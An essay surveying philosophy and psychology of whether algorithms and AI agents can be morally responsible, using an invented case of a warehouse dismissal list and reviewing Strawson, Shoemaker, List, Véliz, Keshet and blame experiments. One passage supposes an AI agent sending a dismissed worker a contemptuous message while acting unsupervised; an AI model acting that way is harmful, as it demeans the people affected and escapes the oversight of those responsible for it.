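# Moral responsibility and solidarity toward algorithms that make decisions

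## What do responsibility and solidarity mean here?

A decision-making algorithm is a computer procedure whose output determines or strongly influences a decision about people. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) lists bail hearings, job applications and the ranking of patients for medical help among its uses. Employers also use algorithms to schedule, rate and dismiss workers, and an algorithm that does this work is called an algorithmic manager. When one of these decisions harms somebody, philosophers and lawyers ask who is responsible. Psychologists ask whom people actually blame and, separately, whom they sympathize and side with.

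"Responsible" has several meanings, and people in these debates often slide from one to another. An invented case helps to distinguish them. A warehouse firm with a hundred employees loses its largest customer and must dismiss ten people. In one version, a manager, Lund, draws up the list from the personnel records: items packed per hour, days absent, and years of service. In the other, an algorithm that the firm bought from a software company scores employees using the same records, and the ten with the lowest scores go on the list. The same ten people are on the list in both versions, and a director signs their dismissal letters. One of them is Pruitt, whose days absent include three weeks in hospital that a clerk forgot to mark as sick leave. She would have kept her job if the clerk had marked those weeks correctly.

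The algorithm in this case could be any of several different things. The simplest is a fixed formula that adds points for speed and subtracts points for each day absent. Lima and colleagues call a model transparent when a person can follow and simulate how it works, and their typical example is linear regression, a weighted sum much like this formula. A machine-learning model is harder to follow. No person writes its rules, which the training process extracts from past records, perhaps of whom earlier managers let go. Many such models are black boxes, though some come with a tool that produces an explanation afterwards, such as the factor that weighed most in the result.

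An AI agent, a language model with access to tools and services, can have still more freedom. The director might tell it only to cut wage costs by a tenth. It could then read e-mails, question staff by chat, propose shorter hours instead of dismissals, or rank people by a standard that nobody at the firm had thought of. Psychologists use the term perceived autonomy for how free an actor seems to be to choose its goals or means. The agent has much more of it than the points formula, so a finding about how people judge one may not hold for the other.

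### Four senses of "responsible"

The question "Who is responsible for Pruitt's dismissal?" can mean four different things, according to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023). The paper adapts this scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the broadest sense. An actor has it just by being a cause of the outcome. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether the actor was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Here the set includes the clerk's slip, the scoring rule, the director's signature and the lost customer. If any one of these had been absent, Pruitt would have stayed. So the algorithm is causally responsible, and we can establish this without settling whether it has a mind. The lost customer is causally responsible too, which shows how little "responsible" implies in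 this sense.

Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Lund's task is to produce ten names, but he also has moral and legal duties to the people he considers. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have only tasks. They also hold that a person's role should be clear, achievable and free of conflict with their other duties. A supervisor who has one hour to check a hundred scores has a duty that is not achievable.

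Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and the duty was meant to prevent. A crime usually requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act. But some liability requires no fault. A manufacturer may owe compensation for a defective product, and an employer for the wrongs of its employees, so the firm might owe Pruitt money even if its directors behaved well. Pruitt cannot sue the algorithm because, as Porter and colleagues note, no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons.

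Someone is morally responsible when what they did makes them a fitting target of praise, blame or a demand for reasons. This usually requires causal responsibility, which is never enough by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person is causally responsible, but it is doubtful that they are to blame. Lund may be in that position if he trusted the records, but not if he knew about the hospital stay and left Pruitt on the list anyway.

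Hart also described capacity-responsibility, which means having the understanding, reasoning and self-control that make someone answerable. Porter and colleagues leave it out of their scheme because they assume human beings have it. That assumption is harmless in Lund's case, but most of the dispute about the algorithm is over whether it has this capacity. If it doesn't, and the people around it lacked knowledge or control, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one seems fairly responsible.

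### Resentment and its targets

Much modern work on moral responsibility starts from the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson, who asked whether blame would still make sense if prior causes fixed everything people do. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) looked at how people feel toward those they deal with. If someone steps on my hand, the pain may be the same whether he slipped while trying to help me or did it out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt in a way I would not resent the accident. Strawson grouped resentment with gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings as reactive attitudes, which are responses to the good or ill will of others.

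Strawson then identified two kinds of plea that make resentment fade. "He didn't know" and "they left him no alternative" excuse the act, but we can still resent the person for other things. "He's only a child" exempts the person from resentment altogether. Philosophers now call these pleas excuses and exemptions, after Gary Watson. Toward someone exempt, we tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing them as somebody to manage, treat, train or avoid. He wrote that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him." This attitude can include fear and pity, but not resentment or gratitude.

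Strawson was contrasting two ways of seeing human beings, but his contrast extends easily to software. The firm that discovers the mistake about Pruitt will correct, retrain or replace the algorithm, and those words belong to the objective attitude. An excuse such as "it had the wrong data" sounds odd for a points formula because it suggests that the formula would have meant well with the right data.

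People swear at machines, but whether that makes the machines responsible depends on what responsibility is. On one reading of Strawson, to be responsible is just to be held responsible by one's community. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, reports that most contemporary philosophers resist this view and say that a responsible person is an *appropriate* target of reactive attitudes such as anger. He lists six things "appropriate" might mean, from "it would not be a category mistake" to "the person deserves it". If Lund knew nothing of the hospital stay, anger at Lund is undeserved but not a category mistake. Anger at a points formula may be a category mistake. An experiment that records how much people blame an algorithm measures their anger, but not whether it is appropriate in any of the six senses.

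### Character, reasons and regard

Strawson's account divides people into those who are open to blame and those who are not, but some people fit neither group. David Shoemaker's examples are psychopaths, people with dementia, and some people with autism or intellectual disabilities, who we often feel are responsible in some ways but not in others. *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Shoemaker, 2011) explains this by splitting moral responsibility into three kinds, and *Precis for Responsibility from the Margins* (Shoemaker, 2018) links each kind to its own family of emotions.

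An act is attributable to someone when it expresses their character, meaning what they care about and are committed to. Admiration and disdain are the fitting responses to such acts. If Lund has always despised people who fall ill, the list reflects his character.

Answerability concerns judgment, and the responses that go with it include regret, pride and disapproval. Pruitt can ask Lund why he chose her. On Shoemaker's account such questions are always contrastive, so she is asking why he put her on the list instead of leaving her off. Only someone who could see the reasons for leaving her off can answer.

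Accountability concerns regard for others. Its responses are anger and gratitude, and anger includes a demand that the offender acknowledge what they did. Meeting that demand takes empathy, so Shoemaker thinks anger at a psychopath is inappropriate, though disdain may still be right. Adults with mild intellectual disabilities can be fair targets of anger even though it would be wrong to criticise them for poor judgment.

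People can be responsible in one of these three senses without the others, and the same might be true of machines. Lima and colleagues think attributability does not apply to AI systems, since it depends on character. They worry more about answerability, because a system that explains its decisions can seem to answer for them, which may be misleading. "Low score: 21 days absent" gives the basis for the decision, but a points formula never considered the case for keeping Pruitt, so it cannot explain why it chose one option over the other. It is less clear whether an agent that had considered and rejected shorter hours could answer for its decision.

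In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, to blame someone is always, at least implicitly, to demand a justification. That demand makes sense only for things that reflect the person's evaluative judgments, so it makes no sense to ask someone to justify their height. She treats what Shoemaker calls accountability as answerability for breaking an obligation to others, and denies that attributability without answerability is responsibility at all. She and Shoemaker disagree partly about cases like the mother who goes on loving a son she judges worthless. Shoemaker thinks the mother's love shows who she is without resting on reasons. Smith thinks it does rest on reasons, such as the mother's history with her son, but admits to seeing no rational way to settle the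 point.

This disagreement matters for algorithms. If Smith is right, we only need to find out whether the list reflects the algorithm's own evaluative judgments, but if Shoemaker is right, two other questions would remain even if it doesn't.

Talbert (2016) raises a different doubt in *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of Shoemaker's 2015 book of the same name. People stay angry at the dead, who will never acknowledge anything, so perhaps some blame does not need a target who can acknowledge it. Talbert's own example is anger at an intelligent being that has treated us with unjustifiable cruelty. This would loosen the conditions on blame, but a formula that cannot be cruel would still not meet them.

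Porter and colleagues use "attributability" in a second sense, to mean that the act was voluntary and the actor could foresee the results. This sense has little to do with character.

### Moral agents, moral patients and the minds people see

A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly and be answerable for it. A moral patient can be wronged, and its interests count for their own sake. Lund and Pruitt are both agents and patients. A baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. Porter and colleagues adopt the view that firms are agents through the people who belong to them. An "AI agent" is software that pursues goals with some independence, but the term doesn't imply that it is a moral agent. Lima and colleagues use "patients" to mean people subject to an algorithm's decisions, a narrower group than moral patients.

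Psychologists use the term mind perception for how people perceive the minds of other beings, which can differ from what those beings are actually like. They usually describe it with two dimensions, agency and experience. Theriault and Young (2014) define agency as the capacity for purposeful, goal-directed action and experience as the capacity for sensations and feelings. For example, we may think that a robot has complex goals but feels hardly any pain, and that a baby feels a lot but has few plans.

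The dimensions matter because moral responses seem to follow them. Bower's *Two dimensions of mind perception* describes a survey in which volunteers compared characters that included a frog, a baby, an adult woman, God and a sociable robot. They thought characters high in agency deserved punishment for a misdeed, and they most wanted to spare characters high in experience from harm. If the same pattern applied to algorithms, people would blame an algorithm they saw as able to plan but not to feel, and would have little concern for it. This is an extrapolation from the survey's characters, however, and the survey cannot show that it holds for an algorithm that draws up a dismissal list.

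*Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017) makes the more basic objection that the two dimensions may describe how people distinguish between beings such as dogs, robots and God, but not how they divide up mental life itself. Someone who rates an algorithm low on experience does not necessarily think of hunger, joy and pain as a single capacity.

People also attribute minds to things that few philosophers would. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, collect studies in which people thank navigation systems and feel sorry for robot vacuum cleaners. They recommend that psychologists study these attributions without deciding whether any AI system really is a person or an agent. Porter and colleagues, by contrast, hold that an AI system is not a moral agent, because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does.

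### Empathy, sympathy and solidarity

Empathy is taking up another's feelings or point of view. Talbert's account of Shoemaker includes both coming to feel what the other feels and coming to see the other's concerns as reasons. Empathy requires attention and some imagination, but not kindness. Lund can picture exactly how Pruitt will read the letter and use this to word it so that she does not complain.

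Sympathy is concern for another's plight, with or without sharing the feeling. A colleague who has never been ill or out of work can sympathize with Pruitt, which requires wanting things to go better for Pruitt. Sympathy can also conflict with blame. Tognazzini discusses Watson's example of a vicious criminal who was himself an abused child, and whose childhood draws us toward pity. We might feel some of the same pity for Lund if we learned that the director had threatened his job.

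Solidarity means standing with others in a shared cause or fate and accepting some loss or hardship for them. The colleague who sends Pruitt a card shows sympathy, while the ninety who offer to give up a tenth of their pay so that all hundred can stay show solidarity. They may not feel much warmth toward the others, just as people strike alongside coworkers they dislike. Theories of solidarity disagree about whether the others must be willing to do the same in return.

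In the invented case all three can go to Pruitt, and Lund has some claim on them too, especially if he hated the task. The algorithm's claim is harder to state. If the firm scraps the software after the mistake is discovered, the software, like Pruitt, has lost its place because of a clerk's slip, but it is far from obvious that the loss harms it.

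## Can an algorithm be morally responsible for a decision?

Accounts of moral responsibility usually describe human beings whose actions have clear, direct consequences, according to *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. To apply these accounts to an algorithm, we have to state their conditions without assuming that the candidate is human. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three such conditions. The entity must be able to judge what is right or permissible and act on that judgment, have reasonable access to the information it needs to judge its options, and have enough control to choose between them. Some philosophers add that it must be conscious, or at least able to feel pleasure and pain. Others add that blame or punishment must be able to matter to it.

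The points formula in the warehouse case fails all of these. It has no options, because the same records always produce the same score. It has no access to the reason for Pruitt's absence, and a letter from the hospital would not change the score until somebody corrected the record. Nobody seriously thinks it feels anything, and deleting it would harm only the firm.

The AI agent is a harder case because it can choose among ways of cutting costs. It could e-mail Pruitt to ask about the 21 days. If she sent back the hospital letter, it would probably take her off the list and explain the change. Its decision would then depend on the reasons much as a decent manager's would, so judged by its behavior, it passes a test of control, knowledge and responsiveness to reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility also requires inner mental states, and they have no agreed test for consciousness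 in such a system. The firm could cut off the agent's access to punish it, but there is little evidence that this would matter to the agent.

### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argued that some software is a moral agent whether or not it has free will or mental states, an idea they called "mind-less morality". They described a system at a chosen "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features an observer decides to track. At that level, a system is an agent if it is interactive (it changes its state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change its state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). An agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil, and they argued that some software meets all these conditions.

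Whether a system counts as an agent depends on the level at which it is observed. The points formula by itself is not an agent, because it produces scores only when someone gives it records and it never changes its own rule. But if the software company's system collected new records every night and refitted the formula to them, an observer who tracked the whole system could count it as an agent. The AI agent meets the criteria more easily, because it can work through the night on one instruction and revise its method as it goes.

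Floridi and Sanders also define good and evil by what an observer can track. An agent is good if all its actions respect a set threshold, which may be a number, and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold is that nobody loses their job for being ill, the AI agent is evil when it relies on the clerk's record and lists Pruitt. If the threshold covers only absences recorded as sick leave, the same agent is good. This may be a sensible way to audit software, but it is far from what people mean by wrongdoing, since a clerk's mistake would not make Lund evil.

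Floridi and Sanders do not argue that algorithms are morally responsible. They call an agent accountable if it is the source of a good or evil action, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states, such as beliefs and aims. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, thinks this separation fails, because identifying someone as a moral agent already means treating them as a proper target of praise or blame. She adds that a tornado also moves without human help, which does not show whether it is an agent. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction for the opposite purpose, to highlight how computers differ from human moral agents. It also raises the question of whether a program that rewrites itself could free its designer from responsibility.

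### The precedent of the corporation

List goes further than Floridi and Sanders and holds that an AI system could in principle be morally responsible. His argument starts from organisations. He defines an intentional agent as anything that represents both how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on the two together. Firms and governments fit this definition, and economists cannot easily explain what a firm does without ascribing goals to it. List had already argued in *Group Responsibility* (2019) that some organised groups bear responsibility over and above that of their members.

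The main example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap. But the gap alone doesn't make the company responsible, just as a hurricane isn't responsible when it does terrible damage for which no person is to blame. The company also needs the right capacities. Well-run companies have compliance departments and ethics committees through which they judge their own conduct, and outsiders can challenge them with reasons and get reasons back, which the philosopher Philip Pettit calls being "conversable".

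List's argument for AI then runs as follows:

1. Any entity that has the capacity for moral judgment, along with the relevant knowledge and control, is fit to bear responsibility.
2. Some corporations have these capacities, although a corporation is not a human being.
3. Nothing about electronic hardware rules them out for an AI system.
4. So an AI system could be morally responsible, and only an examination of a particular system can tell us whether it is.

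None of these premises involves feelings. List treats consciousness as relevant to a different question, whether a system would have a stronger moral status of its own.

An obvious objection to the second premise is that an ethics committee consists of people, who can reason and feel, so perhaps the company responds to reasons only because its members do. Software has no such members. List accepts the difference but replies that what matters is whether the whole entity can respond to reasons, whatever mechanism achieves it. He also thinks the difference favours his view in one way, because a company can act only if some of its members do, while an AI system can run with little or no human input. Its designers' relation to it is somewhat like that of parents to a grown child. This reply shows that capacities that come from its members might be enough for a company, but we still need some evidence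 that software can have such capacities without members to provide them.

List did not claim in 2021 that any AI system was truly conversable. A language-model agent makes the question more pressing, since Pruitt could ask it why she was on the list, dispute the answer and get a considered reply. But that reply might not describe what actually produced the list. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reviews experiments on whether language models can report their own internal states. One of these, by Jack Lindsey, found a limited ability that was highly unreliable and depended on context. People also invent reasons after the fact, so unreliable reports don't rule out the capacity List has in mind, but they do make a good conversation weak evidence of it.

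List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility or legal representatives take full responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's article, objects that requiring AI to be "moral" is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

### Johnson on intending to act

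Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, uses a standard theory of action to reach the opposite verdict. On that theory, behaviour is open to moral evaluation if it meets five conditions: (1) there is an agent with mental states, including an "intending to act"; (2) the agent does something outwardly; (3) its inner state causes what it does; (4) the behaviour has an effect; and (5) the effect falls on someone who can be helped or harmed. Johnson grants that computers meet every condition except the one about mental states. For example, the warehouse agent's internal states cause it to send a list to the director, and the list harms Pruitt.

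Johnson imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary. John shoots her and Jack does not. Their beliefs and desires cannot explain the difference, so Johnson attributes it to John's intending to act, which comes from his freedom. Johnson argues that moral agency requires an intending to act that arises from freedom, and that computers lack this, so they are not moral agents and never can be.

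Johnson considers the reply that some computers, such as neural networks, are not deterministic and may be free in the way people are. She answers that we cannot know whether their unpredictability resembles ours in the respect that matters, which she admits is mysterious. But if we cannot know, we can conclude only that computers might not be moral agents, whereas Johnson concludes that they never can be. Compatibilists, who think people can be free even if prior causes determine what they do, would object that what matters is whether the system acts on reasons in the right way, not whether its unpredictability resembles ours.

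The other half of Johnson's position, that computers are moral entities because people build purposes into them, does not depend on any of this. A landmine that kills a child years after a war behaves automatically, yet we would be wrong to see its explosion as a natural event, since somebody designed it to go off under a footstep and somebody buried it in that field. Johnson applies the same reasoning to a program that spreads a worm across the internet and learns better ways to break in. Its designer and user may not know exactly how it works, but for Johnson that means only that they took a risk. Similarly, the points formula reflects someone's decision to count absence against a worker. We can criticise that rule as unfair without blaming the formula, and then look for the people who chose it.

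### Véliz on feeling

In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no experience. Véliz uses the idea to ask whether there could be a moral agent that feels nothing. Her moral zombies give to charity and betray their friends, but feel no pity and no guilt. She regards algorithms as partial, real-life versions of them, since they already make decisions about hiring and dismissal that people used to make. Her argument is:

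1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Acting for moral reasons requires valuing things and understanding what it is to be harmed.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can do this.
4. Algorithms feel nothing, as far as we have any evidence.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents and cannot be morally responsible.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She uses the same idea to reject the philosopher James Moor's distinction between "explicit" ethical agents, which can identify ethical problems and work out solutions, and "full" ones, which are also conscious and free. Véliz thinks nothing could be an explicit ethical agent without feeling, so the two categories are the same.

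The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Véliz allows that someone who has never given birth can understand another person's labour pains, as long as they know what pain is like. Perhaps, then, understanding can extend somewhat beyond experience, and a system trained on what millions of people have written about losing a job understands something about it. Véliz would answer that nothing about losing a job matters to such a system. That seems a stronger reply, but it moves the argument from understanding to caring. Psychopaths pose a similar problem for her, since they feel pleasure and pain but lack guilt and remorse. She answers that feeling is necessary for moral agency but may not be sufficient.

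Companies are a harder case. No company feels anything, so if the ferry company was responsible in its own right, as List believes, Véliz's third premise is false. She could reply that the responsibility belonged to the people in the company, or that their feelings somehow count as the company's. Anyone who believes in corporate responsibility must accept one of these views or give up the claim that feeling is necessary.

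Some of Véliz's points fit the software of 2021 better than they fit current AI agents. She wrote that you can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, but a good argument often changes what a language model does. She also warned that programmed rules would always be stand-ins for morality. For example, a robot told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. A language model handles that exception easily. Her case against holding a language model morally responsible therefore has to rest on its lack of feeling, and she accepts that machines might one day have values of their own if they came to feel.

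She also argues that treating algorithms as responsible would excuse the people behind them. This is a good reason for a firm not to say that "the algorithm decided", but it isn't evidence about what algorithms are. List is just as worried about firms using software to avoid responsibility, and still thinks that an AI system and the people around it could be responsible together.

### Sampling and choosing

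The newest version of the case against concerns language models specifically. A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a program then selects one, either by taking the most probable or by drawing at random from the likelier ones. It repeats this until the text is finished. Because of the random draw, the same request may produce a list with Pruitt's name on it on Monday and a list without it on Tuesday. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that this variation is no sign of choice:

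1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that commits itself to what it does.
2. To commit itself, an agent must have states that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This sort of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based models, which include most language models, have neither of the capacities in step 2.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

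Keshet explains step 2 with a thermometer. Its display is about the temperature only for the people who read it, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. But when a person sees a dog in the yard, their thought is about the dog for them. Keshet says a language model's text, like the thermometer's display, is about something only for its readers. He says the same of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps or compare several drafts before answering, because they select among drafts by likelihood, consistency or an outside score and do not weigh reasons as reasons.

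Keshet is surely right that randomness is not freedom, but this point matters less than the title suggests. A model set always to take the most probable word makes no random draw, and we would still want to know whether it chooses. The argument therefore depends on step 4. Keshet supports that step partly by saying that training teaches a model to predict human text, which would make its output a product of statistical patterns. This leaves out a later stage, in which developers have the model attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Keshet could reply that this only changes which words are likely. But he accepts that meaning of the human kind may be a physical process. If it is, describing the mechanism cannot by itself prove that meaning is absent, because an equally detailed account of neurons would not mention commitment either.

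His example of promises is more telling. A model may produce a statement that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without treating either as binding. People contradict themselves too, but they can recognise the contradiction as their own and feel some pressure to resolve it. An agent that keeps records of its earlier decisions can revise them when somebody points out a conflict, but this leaves open the original question of whether it is revising its own view or only producing consistent text.

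Fenoglio instead explains commitment as having a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you, and where you bear the consequences if you cannot back up what you said. Having such a place is not an inner capacity, so no test of a model's abilities could show that it has one, and making models more capable would not give them one. In conversations with language models today, only people have such a place. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could make room for artificial systems. This is a significant concession, because companies gained a similar place when the law allowed others to sue them. On Fenoglio's account, a change in the law could conceivably turn a language model into a responsible agent, which Keshet's account rules out.

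### Resentment without a will to resent

On Strawson's account, resentment responds to ill will or indifference, and the points formula shows Pruitt neither, so she has nothing to resent in it. Indifference in this sense means failing to show regard that one could have shown. Lund is indifferent to Pruitt if he can't be bothered to check the 21 days, but the formula can't show regard, so it is exempt and not merely excused.

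Suppose the AI agent writes to Pruitt that people like her are a drag on the team. The message sounds contemptuous, and she would naturally be hurt. On Strawson's account, resenting the agent would make sense only if the message expressed an attitude the agent had toward her, which Johnson, Véliz and Keshet would all deny. It could still be fitting for her to be angry at the director, who allowed the agent to write to staff unsupervised.

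Another question is whether the target of blame must be able to care about it. Coleen Macnamara holds that blame is a kind of message, and that its target must be able to respond by feeling guilty and making amends. On this view, an agent's perfectly worded apology would not be enough. Talbert's point about anger at the dead counts against this requirement, although the dead once had a will and acted from it. If blame responds to the will behind an act, the target need not be able to care about blame. An algorithm with no will is not a fit target on either view, but someone who acts with real malice and is incapable of guilt is a fit target on the second view and not on Macnamara's.

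Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, starts from Strawson too and ends up on the other side. Gogoshin looks at what our practices of praise and blame actually respond to. Consider a man who has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of the match. His friend finds out and resents him, and the sting makes him less likely to do it again. Gogoshin's view is that the resentment acts directly only on his behaviour. It may leave him keeping promises to avoid the sting and not because promises matter, and from outside nobody could tell the difference. In this way, Gogoshin writes, we are "programming one another". The argument can be put in three premises and a conclusion:

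1. To be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of our responsibility practices.
2. Those practices track and cultivate the capacity to behave reliably by moral norms, whatever the reasons behind the behaviour.
3. A robot could have this capacity.
4. So a robot that reliably follows moral norms would be morally responsible, and a member of the moral community.

This makes responsibility a matter of social practice and places it partway along a scale of moral agency. Moral autonomy, acting on moral reasons for their own sake, is at the top of the scale. Gogoshin thinks that many human adults fall short of it, and that a community that demanded it would have to expel many of its members. Daniel Tigard, whose view Gogoshin discusses, allows for partial responsibility in another way, by extending Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility to machines. A system might then be answerable for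 its judgments without being accountable for a lack of regard.

Strawson's excuses count against the second premise, since they concern what lay behind the behaviour. Gogoshin replies that we usually ask about motives only after something has gone wrong, and that the answers are unreliable. That is a fair description of what we do, but people can care about something they are bad at detecting. Gogoshin also holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to follow them. This awkwardly implies that the people we most want to hold responsible are not responsible.

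Gogoshin admits that blame directed at robots would often fall into a "blame vacuum", since a robot cannot feel guilty or receive forgiveness. She answers with Smith's distinction between being responsible and being someone it is appropriate to actively blame. Other institutions would have to help the people a robot had harmed, as they should already do when a human wrongdoer cannot make amends. This does not yet make the warehouse algorithms responsible. The points formula reliably follows a rule, but the rule is arithmetical rather than moral. To be responsible, the AI agent would have to follow moral norms reliably, and Keshet cites a 2025 study by Cheung and colleagues that found amplified cognitive biases in the moral decisions of language models.

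### The manager who only applies the formula

Suppose the director hands Lund the points formula and he copies out the ten lowest scores. His list is the same as the algorithm's, and he has thought about it no more than the algorithm has. An observer who tracks only the records going in and the names coming out would see Lund and the software as the same kind of system.

Unlike the formula, Lund had judgment he could have used. He could have stopped at Pruitt's 21 days and asked her about them, or told the director that the rule punished illness. He also knows what it is to lose a job, and he can feel ashamed. He therefore meets every condition that any of these philosophers sets, and we can blame him for not using his judgment. List would say that Lund plays an enacting role if he acts knowingly, willingly and without coercion. The director has an authorising role and the software company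 a design role, and each may be responsible too.

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, describe a similar position in medicine. They deny that AI systems can bear moral responsibility, and hold that a doctor is responsible for how general knowledge applies to the individual patient. An accurate prediction does not justify a particular treatment for a particular person. But they also think a doctor who refuses, without good reason, to use a tool proven to reduce errors has failed professionally. By the same reasoning, Lund should neither copy the scores blindly nor reject them on a hunch.

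Using judgment is harder than it sounds. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite Rosenbacke and colleagues, who found that clinicians tend not to question an AI system when it agrees with their first assessment. This led to errors in an estimated 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system were. If Lund already suspected that Pruitt was unreliable, a low score might well have stopped him from looking further.

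The director may also have forbidden Lund to change the list or left him no time to check it. Then Lund deserves less blame and the director more. In an extreme case Lund might deserve none, but he would have an excuse, not an exemption. If Pruitt brought him the hospital letter afterwards, she could still expect him to be sorry about what happened and to go back to the director on her behalf.

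## Do people blame an algorithm as much as a human for the same act?

People may blame an algorithm whether or not it can deserve blame, and psychologists have measured how much. Most of them write two versions of a short story in which somebody causes harm, changing only the actor. In the warehouse case, half the participants would read that Lund put Pruitt on the dismissal list, and the other half that an algorithm did. Both groups would then rate how wrong the act was, how much blame the actor deserves and how responsible the actor is, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants are assigned to a version at random, so a reliable difference between the groups must come from the change of actor.

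The experimenter controls the act but not how readers picture whoever performs it. Readers know roughly what a manager can do, but "an algorithm" might make them think of the points formula, or of an AI agent that could have e-mailed Pruitt and asked. If they give the algorithm a lower blame rating, they may hold machines to a lower standard, or they may only have pictured a machine that could not have known better.

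On average, people hold a machine less responsible than a human. But the gap is moderate and seems to shrink in some settings, and in a few stories people blame the machine more.

### The average gap

The broadest evidence comes from *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), which reviews experiments comparing people's responses to a machine partner and to a human partner who performed equally well. Of 11,456 records, 162 studies qualified, and a meta-analysis pooled 468 effect sizes from 146 of them.

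The effect size, Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two groups' average ratings, divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative value here means the machine received less blame than the human.

| Response to the partner | Pooled *g* | 95% interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
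| Agency (capacity to act intentionally) | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Trust as people report it | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 | 25 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.51 means that about 70% of the ratings of machines fall below the average rating of a human. People trust machines and humans about equally, so they rely on a machine about as readily as on a person while thinking it less responsible for what happens. The director could trust the software's list as much as Lund's and still feel that only Lund had made a decision.

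Results also vary widely between studies of responsibility, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 82% of this variation comes from real differences between the studies rather than chance. The gap was −0.63 in nine online studies where participants imagined an interaction, but −0.19, with an interval that included zero, in three laboratory studies where they dealt with the partner in real time. Three studies are too few to show that the gap disappears face to face with a real machine. We also can't tell whether the setting or the type of interaction matters, because all the imagined interactions took place online and all the real ones in a laboratory. Still, most of the experiments below rely on imagined events, so they may overstate how differently people would react to humans and machines in real ones.

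Participants in these studies interacted with a partner, or imagined doing so, rather than reading about Lund and Pruitt as bystanders. Their responsibility ratings covered credit as well as blame, which matters here. The studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, paired one person with one partner, and mostly lasted a single session. The machines were mostly rule-based programs, older machine-learning systems, or devices that a hidden person controlled. None of the eligible studies used generative AI, so the averages describe how people saw machines before they began talking to language models every day.

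### What the machine seems to know

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) is a clear example of the standard experiment. In its story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee for some of the 513 American participants, a subcontracting company for others, and a robot able to make its own decisions for the rest. The story also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether a dry season left many people seriously ill or heavy rain washed the danger away. Each participant read one of the twelve versions.

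Jarvis's knowledge had the most influence on whether participants called the act wrong. They did so when Jarvis knew it would pollute, and mostly did not otherwise. The kind of actor had no overall effect on these ratings. Participants also attributed about as much knowledge, and as little desire to pollute, to the robot as to the employee or the company.

Participants also assigned more blame when the agent knew of the danger, but here, when people fell ill, they blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, whom they blamed about equally. Oddly, they blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. I would treat this result cautiously, because the difference barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance when the robot knew of the danger (*p* = .047) and missed it when the robot did not (*p*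 = .078).

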